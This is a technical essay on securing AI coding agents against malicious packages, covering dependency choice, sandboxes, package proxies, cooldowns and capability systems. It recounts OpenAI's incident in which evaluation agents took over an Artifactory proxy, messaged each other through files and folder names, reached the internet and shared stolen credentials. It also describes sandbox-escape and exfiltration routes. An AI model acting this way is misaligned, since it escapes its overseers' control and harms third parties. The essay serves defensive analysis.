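Agents also choose vulnerable versions when no attacker is involved. Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes proposed by agents and humans. Of the 37,574 dependencies that agents added or updated, 924 (2.46%) had a vulnerability that was public at the time, compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) for humans. A fixed version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. Moving to the fixed version required a new major version, which can break existing code, 37% of the time for agents and 13% for humans. Overall, the agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerabilities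 than they fixed, while the humans' changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

Singla and colleagues point out that the people and agents in this comparison weren't doing the same work. Human proposals contained almost ten dependency changes each and agent proposals fewer than two, which suggests that many of the human ones were bulk updates. Such updates naturally fix a lot of old vulnerabilities. The data therefore show that agents sometimes choose vulnerable versions, but not that they are worse at choosing versions than a person given the same task.

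Agents seem to misjudge packages in large part because they rely on memory. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and asked for a version number next to each library. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers included a version with a known vulnerability. These rates are inflated because they used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. But most of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, and the models tended to pick the same few old releases.

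Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped in this test, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the instruction. Bagmar and Saraf got a perfect score from the same model with a similar prompt, but their agent had to object to one version it could see in a file, while Wang and colleagues' models had to recall a safe one from memory. When Wang and colleagues included safe versions in the prompt, the share of exposed answers fell to between 11% and 28%.

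*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) puts this kind of lookup into the harness. The program intercepts every change an agent tries to make to a project's dependency list, as well as install commands that name a version, and looks up each package in its registry. If the requested version isn't the newest stable release, or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and sends the agent a message giving the right version or asking for a real package. It checks the agent's next attempt in the same way.

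The evaluation of YUL covered 60 tasks in six package ecosystems, using Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Without YUL, Opus wrote an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs (29%) that added the expected dependency, and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, 39 of 42 such runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek ended on the newest release.

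More than half of the outdated versions came from GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps that projects use in automatic build jobs. GitHub Actions have no install command, so the agents typed version numbers from memory and got every one wrong. Without these cases, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. In the few npm runs that counted, neither agent wrote an outdated version, because both used npm's commands. YUL would probably have nothing to do when the agent adds the charting package.

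DeepSeek flagged YUL's messages as possible prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, usually because the suggested releases were newer than its training data. OpenCode passes YUL's message on as an error from the file-writing tool, without naming the source. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user, and Opus never flagged the messages. Attackers could exploit this trust in hooks, since recent npm worms install their own.

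The main problem with YUL is that it treats the newest release as the safest. For known vulnerabilities this is often right, but not always. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write dependency files, it left out the version for 94% of the libraries. They filled in the newest release for these, and 28% of its tasks still contained a known vulnerability. For hijacked packages, treating the newest release as the safest can be badly wrong. On the night of the axios attack, YUL would have rejected an older, clean version and recommended the malicious one, if npm listed that as the latest stable release. A waiting period does the opposite, because it holds back new releases and leaves the older ones available.

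### When the right package turns bad

Axios would have passed the basic checks that night because the name was correct, the package came from npm's official registry, and at first no advisory warned against the version. An npm version of Bagmar and Saraf's hook would probably have let it through too, because the hook checks only packages named in the command or in a listed file, and the malware was in a transitive dependency. TanStack's malicious releases even came from the project's real release job.

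Reading the code is a better test. Opus showed that a model can do this when it unpacked the suspicious Python package, but that was only one small package. An agent that adds thirty-one packages would have to read them all, and reread them after every update. Attackers can also make the code hard to judge, as in event-stream, where the harmful part was encrypted. Even there, a good reader might have found it suspicious that a stream library was decrypting anything.

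A package can also become malicious long after the agent chose it. The charting package may be harmless today and carry a worm next spring, after someone steals its publisher's token. Nesbitt describes how an agent could then install a compromised version without choosing any package. When asked to fix a failing build, the agent regenerates the lockfile, and a backdoored minor release replaces the version the old lockfile had pinned.

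The expected damage from bad packages is roughly the number of installations, times the share that are malicious, times the damage each malicious one does. Better models, prompts and pre-install checks reduce the malicious share, but not the damage once malicious code runs, which depends on what the code can reach. A hijacked charting package can read the same keys on the developer's machine whether a careful or a careless agent chose it.

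## What do the sandboxes of today's coding agents confine?

The controls on coding agents range from lists of forbidden commands to separate virtual machines. The weakest apply only to the command the agent types. The stronger ones also cover every program the command starts, including package code that runs during something like `npm test`.

### Lists of commands

Before a harness runs a shell command, it usually checks the command's text against a set of rules. It refuses commands on a denylist, runs those on an allowlist without asking, and refers the rest to the user or a second model. A project might put `cat *.env*` on the denylist, for example, to stop the agent from printing files that contain passwords.

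Such a rule depends on how a command is written, not on what it does, and many programs on an ordinary Linux system can print a file. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often denylists fail to block an alternative command. They collected 1,709 denylists for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from GitHub projects, with 13,332 rules in total. Their program, ShellSieve, has a language model suggest commands for seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, copying and deleting. It runs each suggestion in a sandbox and keeps those that have the intended effect. Among denylists that blocked at least one command for a given operation, 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one other command for it.

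Lengthening the lists is impractical, because the projects would have had to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely. Even a list that Anthropic builds into Claude Code had a gap, which Chen and Lin reported to the company.

The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because ShellSieve infers a developer's aim from the commands on the list. A developer who forbids the usual deletion command may only want to prevent accidents, in which case it hardly matters that an obscure command can do the same thing. It does matter if an attacker can choose the command. In a smaller test by Hegelich and colleagues, who were promoting their own alternative to such lists, a fixed list of text patterns stopped 43.9% of the attacks.

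Even a complete denylist would do little to confine packages. If the user allows `npm test`, the charting package still has all the access of the developer's account, and it can open a file through Node.js without running a shell command that the harness could check.

### Rules enforced by the operating system

On macOS, agents use Seatbelt, a built-in mechanism that restricts a process to the files, connections and operations that a profile permits. Linux has several tools for this. Bubblewrap starts a process with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing. Landlock lets a process give up access to files outside chosen folders. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel.

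Child processes inherit these limits. If the agent runs `npm install` in such a sandbox, the same rules apply to npm, any install script and every program the script starts. This is a large improvement on command lists, because the rules apply however the code tries to open a file.

Sandbox rules need to cover both files and the network. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that code with free network access could send out SSH keys, while code with free write access could tamper with the system to regain network access. Claude Code routes traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy outside the sandbox that allows only approved domains. The proxy checks the requested hostname but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes exploit this to reach hosts outside the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` gives code a way to send data out.

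The sandboxed process shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. It also uses the developer's file system. A package running in the sandbox can read any file the profile allows, change the project, contact the permitted domains and use any environment variables the harness hasn't removed.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not hooks or outside tool servers. Anthropic also offers a separate program, still a research preview, that runs the whole agent inside the same kind of sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends using either this program, a container, or a virtual machine when letting the agent work without permission prompts.

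### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives its processes a separate file tree, process list and network configuration, but it uses the host's kernel. Its main advantage is that the developer decides what goes in it, so the keys in the home folder are absent unless someone copies or mounts them. An operating-system sandbox, by contrast, often starts with the whole disk readable. A package running in a container can still reach the project, any credentials inside the container and whatever the network rules allow. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

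A user-space kernel adds a layer between the container and the host. The best-known example, Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself. Malicious code then has much less direct contact with the host's kernel, so it can exploit fewer of the kernel's flaws. But gVisor still passes on the files and connections granted to the container, and a package can misuse those just as it could in a plain container. Anthropic's comparison of options for Claude Code does not include user-space kernels.

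A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation available. Small ones, called microVMs, are light enough to start for a single task. Docker Sandboxes can run existing agents in microVMs. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the sandbox blocks outbound traffic unless a rule allows it, but gives the agent direct access to the developer's working folder, so changes appear on the host immediately. Docker's *Local policy* describes a "Balanced" preset that allows traffic to package managers, code hosts and common cloud services.

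It would thus be hard for the charting package to attack the host from a microVM, but the package could still read and alter the reporting tool's source and try to send it to a permitted service. The strength of a boundary doesn't determine how much it lets through. For example, a Seatbelt profile that hides the home folder protects the developer's keys better than a virtual machine with those keys copied into it.

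### What the products allow by default

The following table compares Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, with three agents that run on a developer's machine. The Claude Code and Codex entries are based on documentation from May and June 2026, and the Cursor entries are based on documentation from November.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Cursor | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | User switches it on | On | On for shell commands where possible | Always in a container |
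| File access | Reads most of the computer, writes only in the project | Reads beyond the project, writes only in the project and temporary folders | Reads most of the computer, writes only in the project and temporary folders | Only files in the container |
| Network access | None until the user approves a domain | None | Nearly a hundred built-in domains, including npm and GitHub | On during setup, off while the agent works |
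| Secrets | Readable unless a rule hides them | Readable unless a rule hides them | Readable, including the SSH folder | Available during setup, then removed |
| When a command needs more | Asks the user, and may retry outside the sandbox with permission | Asks the user | A small model decides, and the agent can ask the user if it refuses | User must enable internet access for the environment |

By default, all three local agents let package code read keys elsewhere on the developer's disk. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a later check by the software company makandra, confirms that Claude Code lets such code read the home folder. It advises readers to treat the sandbox as "guardrails, not a jail", while Anthropic lists malicious dependencies among the dangers the sandbox reduces. Both descriptions are fair, because the default sandbox would stop a package from rewriting the shell's start-up file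 but wouldn't hide an SSH key.

Users can tighten these defaults. In Claude Code, they can add a rule that hides the home folder except for the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that limit reading to the project and the system files that common tools need. These profiles can also hide `.env` files inside the project. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that asks before the agent reads outside the project. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, the only file in the SSH folder that commands can read in this mode is the list of known servers.

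The products differ more in how they treat the network. When the agent adds the charting package, Cursor can run the installation in the sandbox without asking, because its list of allowed destinations includes npm's registry. The list also includes GitHub, through which four of the six attacks described earlier could send data. Claude Code asks about the registry's domain the first time. Codex CLI asks before it runs a command that needs the network, and if the user approves a step outside the sandbox, the permission profile no longer applies to that step either. The user can instead turn on the network for sandboxed commands, but this opens every destination unless they also configure domain rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company's own staff work with a managed list of destinations.

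Codex cloud avoids most of these problems by separating installation from the agent's work. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. This protects the secrets from a package whose malicious code runs only when the tests load it. But install scripts that the project has approved run during setup, when they can use both the secrets and the network. An agent that decides halfway through a task to add a charting package can't download it unless the user has enabled internet access.

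Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine, which gives the session a credential limited to the repository. Malware inside the virtual machine could misuse that credential but couldn't steal the full token. Cloud agents also tend not to ask for approval. Cursor's cloud agents never do, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, because each runs on its own machine.

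The agents also react differently when the sandbox doesn't work. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen profile. Refusal is safer when nobody is watching, and Claude Code has a setting for it.

### How often researchers got through

Public evidence on whether these boundaries hold comes mostly from reported flaws and contests. A survey by Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed four patched vulnerabilities in a national database:

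- a flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers, which let a container reach the host's files
- a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that allowed command injection, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10
- a flaw in Claude Code that could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder, with a severity of 8.8
- another flaw in Claude Code that could leak data, including the user's Anthropic key, before the user had agreed to trust the project, with a severity of 7.5

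Rashidi chose these flaws as examples, so their number doesn't show how common such flaws are. Only the runc flaw was in an isolation mechanism. The two Claude Code flaws were in the harness, which would have been outside the sandbox if the user had sandboxed only shell commands.

Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack current products for prize money, introduced a category for coding agents in Berlin in May 2026. Each attack had to work through something an outsider could control, such as a web page or a repository, while the agent did an ordinary task. The organizers excluded attacks that only changed the model's answers or required the user to turn off the protections.

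| Target | Entries | Worked with new flaws | Worked with known flaws | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for the first two days come from the official results in Childs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) and Childs' post the next day. For the third day, Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (2026) records the last success against Codex, and Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports two entries against Claude Code.

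Ten of eleven entries worked, but an ordinary attacker's chances are surely lower, because the contestants had prepared their attacks in advance, the organizers selected among the applicants, and some teams withdrew. Still, the results show that capable teams could break into all three companies' products during normal use. Claude Code was not shown to be safer than Cursor, since the attacks on Claude Code also worked and merely used flaws that someone had already reported.

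The published results do not show how many attacks defeated an operating-system sandbox and how many went around it. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in some of the disclosures, traces the problems in all three tools to similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools that can do more than the task requires, and they ask users to accept risks that users may not be able to judge.

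### Files that leave the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published by the security company Pillar in July 2026, reports seven findings in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The escapes usually required no flaw in the sandbox itself. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it.

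Five of the seven findings had fixes by the time Pillar published them. The other two were in Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google accepted both as valid but left them unpatched, and lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious repository. That is easy to do when developers use agents to explore unfamiliar code. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but the affected companies did fix most of what it found.

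Pillar's scenario begins with prompt injection, but a malicious package doesn't need it. When the agent runs the tests, the package's code runs in the same sandbox and can write to the same project folder. The worms described earlier did this when they planted hooks for Claude Code and automatic tasks for VS Code.

The products now protect some of these files. Cursor blocks sandboxed commands from changing the VS Code folder, the JSON settings of Cursor and Claude Code, and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Cursor's folders for rules and skills remain writable, so a package could still leave a standing instruction for the model. Codex protects its own settings and the Git folder. Anthropic's sandbox for the whole agent blocks several similar paths, but on Linux it decides which files to block at launch, so it misses files created later in the session.

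No list of protected settings can cover the project itself. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run the project's build steps and scripts outside the sandbox. In the charting example, the agent installs the package and all the tests pass. The developer then starts the reporting tool from a normal terminal to look at the charts. The package now runs with the developer's full access, even though the sandbox worked as intended and every company has fixed its reported bugs. With a cloud agent, this happens when the developer downloads the change and runs it.

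The configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex makes a whole folder of development projects writable. This is convenient for an agent that works across several projects, but it lets a package in one project alter the others.

### One boundary for every package

Even if nothing ever left the sandbox, every package inside would have the same access. Let *N*₁ be the access that the first package needs, *N*₂ the access that the second needs, and so on. For all *n* packages to work in one sandbox, the sandbox must allow at least

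*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ,

which is everything that any of them needs. Each package receives all of it, and the charting package needs almost none.

Suppose the reporting tool gets its monthly figures from a database and emails the finished report. Its tests need a database password and connections to the database and a mail server. The developer approves all three because the database driver and the mail package can't work without them. The charting package can now read the figures and email them to a stranger. If the tests used invented figures and a fake mail server, the developer could give the sandbox much less access, but the live service needs the real figures and mail server.

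The boundary also tends to widen over time. In Claude Code, a user can permanently approve a domain that one tool needs, and every later command can then reach it. Claude Code combines the writable folders from personal, project and company settings, and Cursor normally does the same with permitted domains. Companies can limit these additions, but the defaults allow them. The University of Vermont's user guide, *Claude Code Permissions Sandboxing*, notes that a rule allowing Claude Code's commands to read a path overrides one that forbids it, so users can restore read access that an administrator has blocked.

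A stronger sandbox, such as a microVM, makes it harder for the charting package to attack the host, but inside the sandbox the package still has the same files, password and connections as the database driver. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data. A developer could follow this advice by running the charting package as a separate program, in its own sandbox with no network and no access to the project. The reporting tool would send text to the package and receive an image.

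That would work well for charts, but normal installation doesn't set it up, so someone would have to build it. The reporting tool loads the charting package, its thirty dependencies and the database driver into a single process. If code in that process opens a connection to the database, the operating system can check whether the process is allowed to connect, but it can't determine which package made the request.

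## Can an agent fetch packages without gaining a way out?

If a sandbox had no network, the charting package couldn't send anything out, but the agent couldn't install it either. To install a package, the agent only has to name it and receive some files. The usual ways of delivering those files give the agent, and any package code that runs alongside it, more access than this requires.

### Registries, proxies and mirrors

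Letting the sandbox reach only the registry's domain still leaves a way out, because a domain rule doesn't distinguish downloads from uploads, and npm accepts new packages at the same address from which it serves existing ones. Malicious code in the sandbox could use a stolen publishing token, or one that the attacker supplied, to publish a package containing the developer's files. From about January 2027, GitHub plans to stop npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly, so that a person must approve each upload before it becomes public. That should slow worms, but the data would already have left the sandbox.

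A domain rule also allows every package in the registry. Nesbitt suggests restricting agents to particular registries and groups of packages, as companies already do on their build servers.

With a package proxy, the sandbox can contact only the proxy, which fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. A company can then log every download and block bad versions in one place. But the proxy has the internet access that the sandbox lacks, and it uses that access at the request of code inside the sandbox. Anyone who can make the proxy fetch something other than a package can use it as a confused deputy.

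A vetted internal mirror holds only packages that someone has approved. A separate job copies them in, so the mirror doesn't need internet access when an agent asks for a package. If the charting package isn't there, the agent has to wait for approval or pick another one.

### OpenAI's package proxy

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' ability to attack software when the agents got out of their test environment through a package proxy and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

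OpenAI ran its training and evaluation tasks in separate containers, where agents typically had a shell, Python and a way to install packages. It controlled the network separately from the containers. To keep the containers from contacting public registries directly, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy. It wanted the proxy to allow necessary installations with less outside access and to make installations more reliable. Some tasks could also read web pages through a separate cache.

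Many of the tasks used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline, but agents could write files with it without exploiting any flaw. On May 12, an agent that lacked a data file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store to exchange messages. Between May and July, agents also found several flaws in Artifactory, took control of it and used it to reach the internet.

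OpenAI had warnings. An internal team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were misusing Artifactory, but decided not to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. By July 8, agents were on the internet again. They were also exchanging messages again, this time by writing them as folder names.

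The agents' access to Artifactory went well beyond what they needed to install packages:

| | What the tasks needed | What the agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The packages for the task | A store shared with many other tasks |
| Writing | None | Files, and later folders, that other agents could read |
| Credentials | At most one for each run | One credential for many tasks |
| Contact with other agents | None | Messages that remained after a run ended |
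| Internet | None | No direct access, but a service that had it |

### What would narrower access have changed?

Truly read-only access would have prevented the original message board, since agents made it with ordinary write access. They used the board to request missing files, and on July 10 one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them there for the others. A separate store for each run would have kept one agent's discoveries from helping the next, and would have removed any files left behind. On July 19, agents in another evaluation regained administrator access to Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left in its cache.

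An agent with a read-only credential may still be able to send messages. A caching proxy stores something whenever an agent requests a new package, so other agents can detect the request if they can see what the proxy has stored. OpenAI gives an example, based on behaviour it saw in training, in which an agent writes questions and answers into web addresses that a shared page then lists. Preventing this requires giving agents separate views of the store as well as read-only access.

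Neither measure would have fixed the flaws in Artifactory. Agents began their June takeover with the shared credential, so withholding it would have blocked that route. But they got out again in July, two days after OpenAI removed the credential from new tasks and blocked the known flaws. An agent that may only request packages can still send its requests to a large, complicated program, which in this case had internet access.

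The damage from a flaw in the proxy depends on the proxy's own access. If a separate firewall had let Artifactory contact only the registries it served, agents that took control of it could not have reached the rest of the internet, though they could still have tried to publish data to those registries. An internal mirror with no outgoing connection would have prevented that too, but agents that controlled it could still have changed the packages that others install. At OpenAI, agents did replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own, but the company found no evidence that anything ran the replacement.

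OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment and required every task there to run in a microVM. Its new design assumes that any task or supporting service may be compromised. For high-risk tasks, it applies two independent sets of network rules, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, and it aims to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These tasks may not reach the internet even through another service, as the agents did in July. They may still use a cached internet-access service for specific workflows, and that service could become the next way out if it has broad access of its own.

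In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar blames poor basic engineering more than the models' values, and asks why ordinary monitoring of network traffic didn't expose the agents sooner. The evidence only partly supports this account, because an alarm went off on June 27, eleven days before the agents got out again, but staff let the evaluation continue.

These agents were also unusual. OpenAI had asked them to attack software and had not applied its normal safeguards, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype trained to be persistent. The 898 test tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, Codex's normal harness and instructions cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure to under 1% of its previous level. An agent adding charts is therefore much less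 likely to attack its package proxy. But malicious code inside the charting package might well attack the proxy, and instructions to the model have no effect on that code.

### Fetching in one place, running in another

Nesbitt recommends that agents never install and run a package in a single step. For the charting package, this could work as follows:

1. The agent, in a sandbox with no network, adds the package's name to the project's dependency list.
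2. A separate fetching process outside the sandbox reads the list, works out the dependency tree and downloads the files. It has network access but none of the project's secrets, and it doesn't run anything it downloads.
3. The fetching process checks the files against the lockfile's hashes, and presents any new lockfile entries for review.
4. The sandbox receives the files as a read-only folder, and the agent runs the tests there, still without a network.

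In this design, the agent never contacts the proxy. It only edits a text file, which gives it far fewer ways to exploit a flaw, although it could still attack the fetching process with a malformed dependency list. The charting package's code runs only where it has no connection to the outside. Package managers already support parts of this arrangement. For example, `pnpm fetch` fills a local store without running package scripts, according to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*.

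The dependency list can carry data out. Malicious code in the sandbox could add a dependency with a web address that points to the attacker's server and contains a stolen password. The fetching process would then send the password to the attacker when it tried to download the package. By default, npm 12 refuses Git repositories and web addresses as sources for both direct and transitive dependencies. pnpm's default covers only transitive ones, so a fetching process based on pnpm needs its own rule for the project's direct dependencies. Invented package names could still carry small amounts of data, but only to someone who can see the requests for them.

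### Running nothing during the download

The fetching process is safe only if downloading a package doesn't run its code. In early December 2026, the main package managers had these defaults:

| Tool | Package code during installation | Waiting period for new versions |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skipped unless the project approves it | Optional |
| pnpm 11 and later | Blocked unless the project approves it | One day |
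| pip | Can run when pip builds a package from source | Optional |
| uv | Can run when uv builds a package from source | Optional |
| Cargo | Build scripts run when the project is compiled | Optional |

pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm, as Robert found from the registry's own dates. It is also stricter than npm, because an unapproved script makes the whole installation fail, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes that npm's block also covers packages that have no install script but contain a file telling npm to compile them. Previously, npm started that compilation automatically.

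Python packages come either ready-made or as source code that the installer has to build. Building from source can run arbitrary code by design, according to the changelog of uv, a newer alternative to pip. By default, pip accepts both forms, but it has an option to accept only ready-made packages. A process that fetches Python packages therefore needs that option or a second sandbox for building them.

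Cargo, Rust's package manager, can download packages without compiling them. The packages' build scripts run in the next stage, which should already be offline.

The lockfile's hashes protect against a proxy that serves altered files if the hashes come from somewhere the proxy can't change. A hash recorded before agents tampered with the cache would have exposed the replacement. Hashes are less useful when the agent first adds the charting package, because the lockfile would record the hash of whatever arrived.

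pip gained experimental lockfiles in version 26.1. When Willison (2026) locked two Python programs and their dependencies, the file came to 519 lines, which is a lot for a reviewer to read. Nesbitt would have agents install exactly what an existing lockfile lists, and stop for review when a task requires a new dependency.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore versions published within the last few days. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* explains that people detect and remove the vast majority of malicious uploads to Python's registry within hours, so a developer who waits a week benefits from their work.

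Support for waiting periods has spread quickly. Willison lists seven tools that added or improved it between September 2025 and April 2026, including npm, pnpm, pip and uv. Cargo followed with Rust 1.100, released on November 12, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026).

The publication date has to come from someone other than the publisher. Composer, the PHP package manager, added other security rules in version 2.10 but left out a waiting period because publishers could set the date themselves. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) explains that an attacker could have backdated a malicious release. A release's age can also mislead if the registry lets publishers add files to old releases. Python's registry now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

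A company's own mirror can accidentally turn off the waiting period by omitting publication dates. According to Cargo's design document, Rust's *cargo_min_publish_age* (2026), Cargo doesn't hold back versions without a date, so mirrors are expected to pass the dates on. Bundler, the package manager for Ruby, also doesn't hold back undated versions, according to Shibata (2026) in *Cool down before you install*, and some older private registries don't supply dates. A company that sets up a mirror to make its agents safer should therefore check that the mirror passes on the dates.

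Outdated software or a misspelled setting can also keep a waiting period from taking effect. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions a compromise at Nx in which an old version of pnpm ignored the waiting period. According to npm's changelog, npm 12 by default only warns about an unknown setting in its configuration file, so a misspelled waiting-period setting does nothing.

An agent with a shell can also override the setting. In npm, a command-line option overrides the project's configuration, and in Cargo, an environment variable can turn the check off. The agent might do this just to get an installation to work. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* quotes the message npm shows when it blocks a version for being too new, which includes a cutoff date but suggests that the version probably doesn't exist. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks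 with uv* warns that uv's error doesn't mention the waiting period at all.

An agent can't skip the waiting period for new releases if a package proxy enforces it and the agent has no other path to the registry. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that holds back new npm and Python releases for seven days. In its first twelve days, the proxy refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular tools. *Announcing the crates.io Cooldown Proxy* (2026) describes a free public proxy for Rust developers that withholds new packages for 1 to 30 days.

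The wait sometimes interrupts ordinary work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes automatic builds that failed because a transitive dependency was less than a day old. Waiting can also delay an urgent security fix. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for routine updates from its Dependabot service, but security updates still go out immediately. pnpm's command for repairing vulnerabilities can also exempt the fixed versions.

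Exceptions also carry risks. Cargo's designers left out a list of exempt package names because users would forget to remove an entry after an urgent update, and every later version of that package would then skip the wait. They also made Cargo fail when no version is old enough. If it fell back to a newer version, an attacker who had hijacked an account could publish a malicious release and withdraw all the safe ones, and Cargo would select the malicious one.

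Cargo's designers accept that widespread waiting could delay the discovery of some bad releases, but they expect people to choose different waiting periods. They also point out that automated scanners would still examine new versions, and that a maintainer whose account has been hijacked would have time to notice. That is probably enough for most hijacked releases, though not for malware as well hidden as event-stream's.

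## How does a capability system limit code, and how have such systems fared?

A capability system attaches access to references, and each piece of running code can hold different references. Sandboxes attach access to processes instead. The idea of capabilities dates from the 1960s. The theory has held up well, but few systems built on it have gained many users.

### Lists and references

The term "capability" comes from Dennis and Van Horn, who in 1966 described an operating-system core that keeps, for each process, a list of the things it may use. A program picks an item by its position in the list but cannot alter the list. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that this early design could do most of what critics later declared impossible.

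*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contrasts a capability with an access control list, which is attached to an object and lists who may use it, much as ordinary file permissions do. Besides least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that users share as little machinery as possible, because any shared variable could carry information between them.

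Textbooks often show access as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access control list stores a column and a capability list stores a row, so the two can look like the same information in a different order. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this the equivalence myth. The table shows who has access at one moment, but not how access can change. An access list also has to name the parties it covers, so in practice it names user accounts, which rarely change. A capability system can treat every running object as a separate party, even if a program creates thousands of them a second. Miller and colleagues compare several mechanisms in this way:

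| | Unix file permissions | "POSIX capabilities" | Unix file descriptors | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always bring the right to use it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a program choose which right it is using? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a program create new parties with their own access? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does passing on a right require access to the recipient? | No | Yes, through an access list | Yes, through an access list | Yes |

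POSIX capabilities are a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a process change the owner of any file on the system.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, lost a billing file in the 1970s. Customers ran a compiler from a system folder. The compiler kept usage statistics in that folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

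Hardy describes the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output to other folders, but customers had good reasons to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two, and files were not the only resources that needed protection. At one point the rule for opening a file had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

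With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file from the start, and the customer would pass it a second reference for the debugging output. The attack worked because the customer supplied the file's name while the compiler supplied the right to write to it. A capability reference combines the two, so whoever chooses the file must also supply the right to write to it. A customer without access to the billing file would have no reference to it to pass to the compiler.

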